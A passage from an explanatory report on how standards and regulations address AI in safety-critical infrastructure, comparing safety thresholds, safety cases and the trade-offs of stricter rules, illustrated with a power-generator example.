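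A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this description into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

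Until such requirements are ready, developers must argue for themselves that a system is safe. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) recommends precaution where consequences can be severe, and says that developers need "alternative safety arguments" because AI methods differ so much from those in conventional standards. One way to present such an argument is a safety case, which Myklebust and colleagues compare to arguing in a court of law. The developer claims, for example, that the model cannot block the protective system, and supplies wiring diagrams and test results as evidence. A safety case can cover matters that no standard mentions, but its quality depends on how critically an independent reviewer examines it.

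The numerical limits apply in full to railways, which do not currently use AI in functions such as the control of train speed or doors. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to the need for trust and higher safety levels. It reports that Copenhagen's metro has speed control at SIL 4 and door control at SIL 3. Developers typically aim for 80–99% accuracy in AI models, which is far from the limits at those levels, although accuracy and hourly failure rates are not directly comparable.

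### Thresholds and processes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also preparing a profile for critical infrastructure, announced in April 2026, which will adapt its general AI risk framework to that field. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short concept note, lists needs such as deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, but sets no numerical limits. Most demand-forecasting models are already deterministic, but that does not make them reliable.

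| Document | Status | Measurable safety threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology | voluntary | none, operators choose their own |
| EU AI Act | binding, infrastructure duties apply from December 2027 | none, accuracy must be "appropriate" and declared |
| IEC 61508 | technical standard | limits on dangerous failures, met for software mainly through development methods |
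| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | informative report | none, classifies uses and technologies |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | in preparation | not yet settled |
| NIST profile | in preparation | none in the concept note |

A regulator can check fairly easily whether a company meets a process requirement, such as keeping logs or having a shutdown procedure. But a company can meet such requirements and still have an unreliable model. A numerical limit addresses reliability directly, but testing cannot verify the strictest limits. A more practical approach is to set numbers for things a company can measure within months, such as false shutdowns per year, the time it takes to return to conventional control, and how many hours staff can run the plant without the model.

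### Whether the rules should be stricter

Voluntary advice is weak protection when the company that saves money with AI suffers only part of the harm from a failure. In a blackout, a utility may lose some revenue, while its customers lose heating and hospitals have to run on emergency power. Binding rules would also help operators negotiate with suppliers, since a small water utility has little power to make a large manufacturer disclose its AI components. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are improving security monitoring, and calls for strict governance. Lee runs Dragos, an industrial security company that would benefit from more spending on monitoring, but the SANS survey supports part of the concern. Of its respondents, 34% reported a cyber incident in their industrial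 systems in the past year, 1.7 times the 2025 rate.

Strict rules can also delay systems that would make a plant safer. Suppose one type of generator has 40 dangerous failures a year across a country, and a model would prevent 15 of them but cause three. Each year of delay then allows 12 more failures than there would have been with the model. If the model would instead cause 30, each year of delay prevents 15. Nobody can tell which case applies without evidence, so a rule that requires useful evidence is worth some delay, but one that requires unobtainable evidence is effectively a ban. Plants would then keep relying on the people and older equipment that the model was meant to improve on, and nobody would have to justify the failures of either again.

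Old equipment also makes uniform rules hard to follow. The IT Nerd quotes John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, who considers the OT Cyber Coalition's recommendations good advice but says such guidance often doesn't account for conditions in existing plants. Some systems have run for decades, and operators cannot easily replace them or even isolate them from the rest of the network. If a rule required every plant with AI to separate its networks by a fixed date, some plants might have to interrupt the service the rule was meant to protect.

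Railway standards writers are trying to relax the rules for low-risk software. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to a software standard that would acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical and give examples. It would also clarify that the standard's restrictions on software design do not strictly apply to support tools. The amendment would avoid treating a program that sorts maintenance reports like one that controls a train's speed.

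The generator example supports the same approach. A model that only recommends repairs needs modest rules, as long as staff keep up their normal inspections. A model that can stop the machine should meet a limit on false shutdowns, and one that replaces the protective system should meet the same failure limit as the equipment it replaces. Regulators would need to check what a model does, because a company could avoid the strictest rules by calling a model advisory when staff in practice approve every recommendation.

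Companies can collect some of the evidence before giving a model any control, by running it alongside the existing system and recording when it would have stopped the generator. A year of records would be enough to identify a model that would stop a healthy generator five times a year. The records would be much less useful for detecting missed faults, because a single generator may have no faults in a year. Operators of similar machines would therefore have to share their records.
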